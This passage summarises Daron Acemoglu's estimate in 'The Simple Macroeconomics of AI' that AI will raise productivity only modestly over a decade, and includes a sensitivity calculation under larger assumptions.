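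Economists who start from today's AI expect far less. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Daron Acemoglu estimates that within ten years AI will profitably take over or assist with about 4.6% of tasks and cut their costs by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year. He bases the cost estimate on two early studies, one of people writing with ChatGPT and one of customer-support agents using an AI assistant, and the tools have improved greatly since. But even if AI affected five times as many tasks and saved twice as much on each, productivity growth would rise by only about 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points a year.
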